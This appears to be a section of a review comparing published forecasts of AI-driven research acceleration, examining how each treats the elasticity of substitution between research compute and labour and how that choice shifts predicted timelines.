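Forecasters have made little direct use of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ. One forecast uses the lower estimate to set the bottom of a range, and another uses their headcount data. The others choose σ by judgement, borrow a figure from the wider economy, or assume a functional form that keeps the algebra simple. The forecasts also differ in how they treat research compute, which is the only input to better algorithms in one and is left out of another.

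### Coding labour and chips in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It simulates how AI systems first take over coding at a leading company, then the choice of experiments, and finally all of AI research. A CES function combines research compute, K, and coding labour, L, into what the model calls experiment throughput:

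X = [γ(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The median ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87. The exponents, 0.65 on compute and 0.5 on coding labour, are separate penalties for doing more in parallel, so doubling the chips raises effective compute by 57 per cent and doubling the coders raises effective coding labour by 41 per cent. Coding labour is a CES combination of many tasks, with a ρ of −2 (σ of one third), so an AI system that codes very well but cannot do some of those tasks adds little.

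The elasticity of 0.87 applies to the inputs after the penalties. Raw compute and raw coding labour enter the formula with exponents of about −0.10 and −0.08, so the elasticity between them is 0.91 to 0.93, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. This is the range to compare with Whitfill and Wu's results.

The forecasters based the throughput function on estimates of extreme cases, such as how much research would slow down with a tenth of the compute, or speed up with unlimited coding labour. Their 90 per cent range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present pace. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 20, which at a ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a compute weight of 0.63, close to compute's share of OpenAI's research budget. If the weight stays at 0.63, a maximum speed-up of 2 times implies a σ of 0.60, and one of 201 times implies 0.92. The median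 therefore summarises very uncertain judgements and does not come from Whitfill and Wu's regressions. The AI Futures Project states that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The elasticity matters most for the period in which AI systems take over coding. The group's previous model did not include experiment compute, and adding it delayed the median date for full automation of coding by about one year, out of a total shift of about five years. After coding is fully automated, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the company has too few chips to run all the code its AI systems can write.

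An explosion is still possible in the model because of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste multiplies throughput, so a company whose taste doubles gets twice the research from the same chips, whatever ρ is. Progress can accelerate on taste alone if, as algorithms improve, taste doubles often enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would instead take about 20 per cent longer than the one before if only taste improved.

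This is one answer to the complaint that Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out the quality of labour. It may be too generous, because researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly by running experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow the growth of taste as well as the testing of ideas. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks the forecast could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it omits the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer chips. Partly for that reason, Lifland puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the forecast model.

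The value of −0.155 is from the December 2025 version, and the forecasts have changed since. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A second update later in the year moved the dates slightly earlier again and changed the modelling in ways that gave the AI Futures Project somewhat more confidence in them.

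METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a much simpler model, which uses Cobb-Douglas and took about 15 hours to produce. It assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, the remaining work limits the gain in labour to 1/(1 − f), so 99 per cent automation multiplies labour by 100. With compute fixed and weighted at two thirds, research effort would then rise 4.6-fold at METR's σ of 1 and 3.3-fold at a ρ of −0.155. The choice between the two values makes only a modest difference to a forecast that stops at 99 per cent automation.

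### Forethought's explosion with fixed compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts at a point that the other models take years to reach. An AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and its stock of chips stays the same. Davidson and Houlden then simulate how fast software improves. They estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and a roughly 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

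The forecasters assume a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and call this an important assumption. Compute limits enter their forecast in two places. The first is the initial speed-up, which they put at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their formula gives 15, and surveys of researchers gave values above and below that. They chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

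Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that with a tenth of the compute they would progress 40 per cent more slowly. Under Cobb-Douglas, that implies an exponent of about 0.22 for compute, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 0.7 implied by the guess of the DeepMind researcher quoted earlier. The mismatch is worse if compute and labour are complements, because losing chips should then slow progress more than gaining them speeds it up. Researchers may be bad at answering this kind of question.

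Forecasts also use the elasticity when estimating the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cognitive labour doubles with compute fixed. Progress accelerates if this figure is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, from a study by Epoch AI of how efficiently computer-vision models train. They raise it to 4 to allow for smarter models and for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find algorithms that work only on larger clusters, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time.

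The cut from 4 to 3 looks too small for the formula they use. With equal weights, compute would have produced half of past progress if compute and the number of researchers had grown at the same rate. Removing compute's contribution would then lower the estimate from 4 to 2, and their later adjustments would bring it to about 0.8 instead of 1.2. With the same relative uncertainty, the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump would fall from 58 to 39 per cent. The cut should be even larger if compute grew faster than the number of researchers.

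Forethought makes the smaller cut on the grounds that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and rising compute has not let anyone run more of those. This is a fair point about the past, but it assumes the frontier-experiment version of research, for which Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ close to zero, while the simulation uses a σ of 1. A forecaster who counts frontier experiments when measuring past returns should also count them when predicting what extra labour can do.

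This forecast uses neither Whitfill and Wu's σ nor their headcount series. Its result depends on σ more than the published range suggests, because the simulations vary the speed-up and the returns but always use the Cobb-Douglas form, which fixes σ at 1. If σ were below 1, the returns would fall as AI labour accumulated. In the simulations, they fall only as software approaches its ultimate limits, which the forecast puts 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

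### Progress tied to compute

At the other extreme, labour does not matter at all. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. In their main model, research compute is the only input to algorithmic progress:

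Ȧ ∝ A^(1 − β) × K_res^λ

When compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency soon grows at λ/β times that rate. Training compute grows in step with research compute, and the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. Halving growth in compute therefore halves growth in the time horizon. A software-only explosion cannot happen in the model, because adding AI labour has no effect when the chips are fixed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the model as accurate only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

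They chose the assumption because it is plausible and makes the relation simple. OpenAI's projections, as reported in 2025, show its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. Under this assumption, that slowdown means AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they reach it seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

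The experimental evidence concerns a different part of the model, the link from training compute to ability. Within each of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the training compute varies. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both families. This supports the link but cannot show whether researchers matter for finding better algorithms.

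An appendix adds human labour in Cobb-Douglas form. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, but that was compute's share in Ho and Whitfill's growth accounting, so the two weights seem to be swapped. Correcting this lowers labour's weight and brings the cut closer to 50 per cent.

The difference is small because human staff grow slowly, about 1.6-fold a year according to the appendix. AI labour can grow much faster. Suppose compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, labour has a weight of one third, and compute growth then halves. If staff still grow 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by 46 per cent. If AI systems make labour grow tenfold a year, it falls by only 19 per cent, and at about 35-fold a year it does not fall at all. Leaving labour out of a forecast was a reasonable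 approximation while people did the research, but once AI systems do the research, it requires a strong assumption about σ.

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026 is already hard to reconcile with the compute-only version, unless growth in compute for experiments sped up too. This forecast doesn't use Whitfill and Wu's σ or headcount data either. Its compute figures come from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI, and its staff growth figures come from Epoch AI.

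### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, try to do without σ. They call the 2025 estimates inconclusive, and doubt that anyone understands how people, AI systems and chips combine well enough to write down the right function. Instead they ask how much more research a company gets done when its models become slightly more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if

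returns to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the first term at 1, by the growth accounting described earlier. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models gain about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

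The first term is based on the assumption that staff triple every year, which Whitfill and Wu's headcount series and Epoch AI's data support. The threshold is not very sensitive to this assumption. If staff only doubled each year and labour had a third of the budget, the threshold would fall from 15.4 to 13.5 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the comparison suggests that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

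The 9 per cent figure is calculated as if a fourfold gain in people's productivity were a fourfold gain in research effort. They note that the gain in research effort is smaller, because labour is only part of research. With compute fixed and weighted at two thirds, a fourfold rise in labour raises research effort by only 2.9 per cent per point under Cobb-Douglas, 1.8 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 per cent at σ = 2.58. So far the elasticity hardly affects the conclusion, because the gain is well below the threshold at all three values.

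How much labour would have to grow depends heavily on σ. An average gain of 15 per cent a point over 16 points requires research effort to rise about 12-fold. At σ = 2.58, labour would have to rise about 54-fold, which a company could achieve by running more or better AI researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) it would have to rise 1,600-fold, and at σ = 0.87 about 300-million-fold. At σ = 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough, because research effort could not exceed one and a half times its starting level. Forecasters who measure the gain per point directly don't need to know σ today, but extrapolating that gain requires an assumption about σ.

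### An explosion in 49 per cent of simulations

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, is the most recent of these forecasts and the easiest to misread. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49 per cent of its simulation draws with chips and staff held fixed. But the model includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli writes that compute for experiments "appears nowhere in the model".

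The model divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI systems become more capable, they can do more of the tasks, and as they become more efficient, the same chips can do more work on the tasks already automated. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

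Tadepalli turns each requirement into a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, it is

r_C = k × s × g_h / [(1 − σ) × g_R]

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, s is the share of that growth due to software, k describes how quickly long tasks thin out, and g_R is the growth rate of staff. The central estimates give 3.45. The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, so it usually determines the result.

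This σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Its central value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, and ultimately from evidence on capital and labour. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier experiments helps justify a lower limit of zero. Their higher estimate exceeds the model's upper limit of 0.83. Tadepalli acknowledges that their results bear on the task elasticity only indirectly. The staff growth comes from Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI and Epoch AI's headcount data, not from Whitfill and Wu's series.

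Learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability ratio is 1.35 even at σ = 0 and about 8 at σ = 0.83, so it exceeds 1 across the whole range. The calculation omits the elasticity between labour and compute, so the importance of that elasticity cannot be inferred from this result.

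A rough extension suggests that omitting experiments could change the result substantially. Suppose research also needs experiments, which have a Cobb-Douglas weight of two thirds and run on a fixed stock of chips. Only a third of the return to efficiency then feeds back into research. If research compute and staff grew equally fast in the past, the efficiency ratio drops from 1.07 to 0.36, and the share of simulation draws in which it exceeds 1 falls from 56 per cent to about 1 per cent. If labour could easily replace experiments, with a σ of 2.58, the whole return would eventually feed back into research and the original result would roughly hold.

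The 49 per cent figure assumes that experiments never run short. It is the share of draws from ranges that span the published evidence, and Tadepalli stresses that even under that assumption it is not a probability. The finding that efficiency matters more than capability is more robust, and nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the disputed rate at which efficiency improves.

### One forecast at four elasticities

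To see how far σ can move a forecast, one can keep Forethought's median assumptions and replace its Cobb-Douglas function with the general CES one. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency becomes

Ȧ/A = g₀ × F(1, 231 × A^0.6) × A^(−0.25)

A starts at 1 on the day AI systems take over all research, and g₀ is the earlier pace, a doubling every three months. F gives its inputs equal weights, and the first input is the fixed stock of research compute. The 231 is the jump in labour, which is 30 times 7.7. Thinking 30 times as fast counts in full, but having 30 times as many researchers counts as only 7.7 times because they duplicate each other's work. As A rises, the company can run more copies of the AI systems, but new ideas get harder to find. The calculation leaves out Forethought's ultimate limits on software.

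| σ | Initial speed-up | Time for 4 doublings of efficiency | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 9 months | 45 years |
| 0.87 | 8.7 times | 7 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 15 times | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 2.58 | 79 times | 3 days | 5 days |

Four doublings equal a year of software progress at the old pace. Twenty-four equal six years of software progress, which Forethought counts as three years of AI progress because software has supplied about half of the total. Forethought's headline result is about reaching that point within a year. With these inputs, the company does so at σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) but not at σ = 0.87, the AI Futures Model's value. Starting from Forethought's more cautious speed-up of 8 would lengthen the Cobb-Douglas time to about six months, still within the year.

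The results for σ = 0.87 and σ = 1 differ by only a month in the third column but by more than two years in the fourth, because labour keeps growing while the number of chips does not. The bottom row's five days is not a credible forecast, since training a large new model can take longer than that and the row's initial speed-up is far above the top of Forethought's range. Anyone who accepts that range already doubts that σ stays at 2.58 for so large an increase in labour.

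Two other choices change the result about as much. Weighting compute at two thirds, in line with OpenAI's budget, lengthens the Cobb-Douglas time for 24 doublings from three months to about 18 months. The table also assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need. If they do, as Davidson argued in reply to Whitfill and Wu, effective research compute grows in proportion to A, and the time for 24 doublings at σ = 0.5 falls from 45 years to about three months. That is probably too fast, because of the risk of double counting described earlier.
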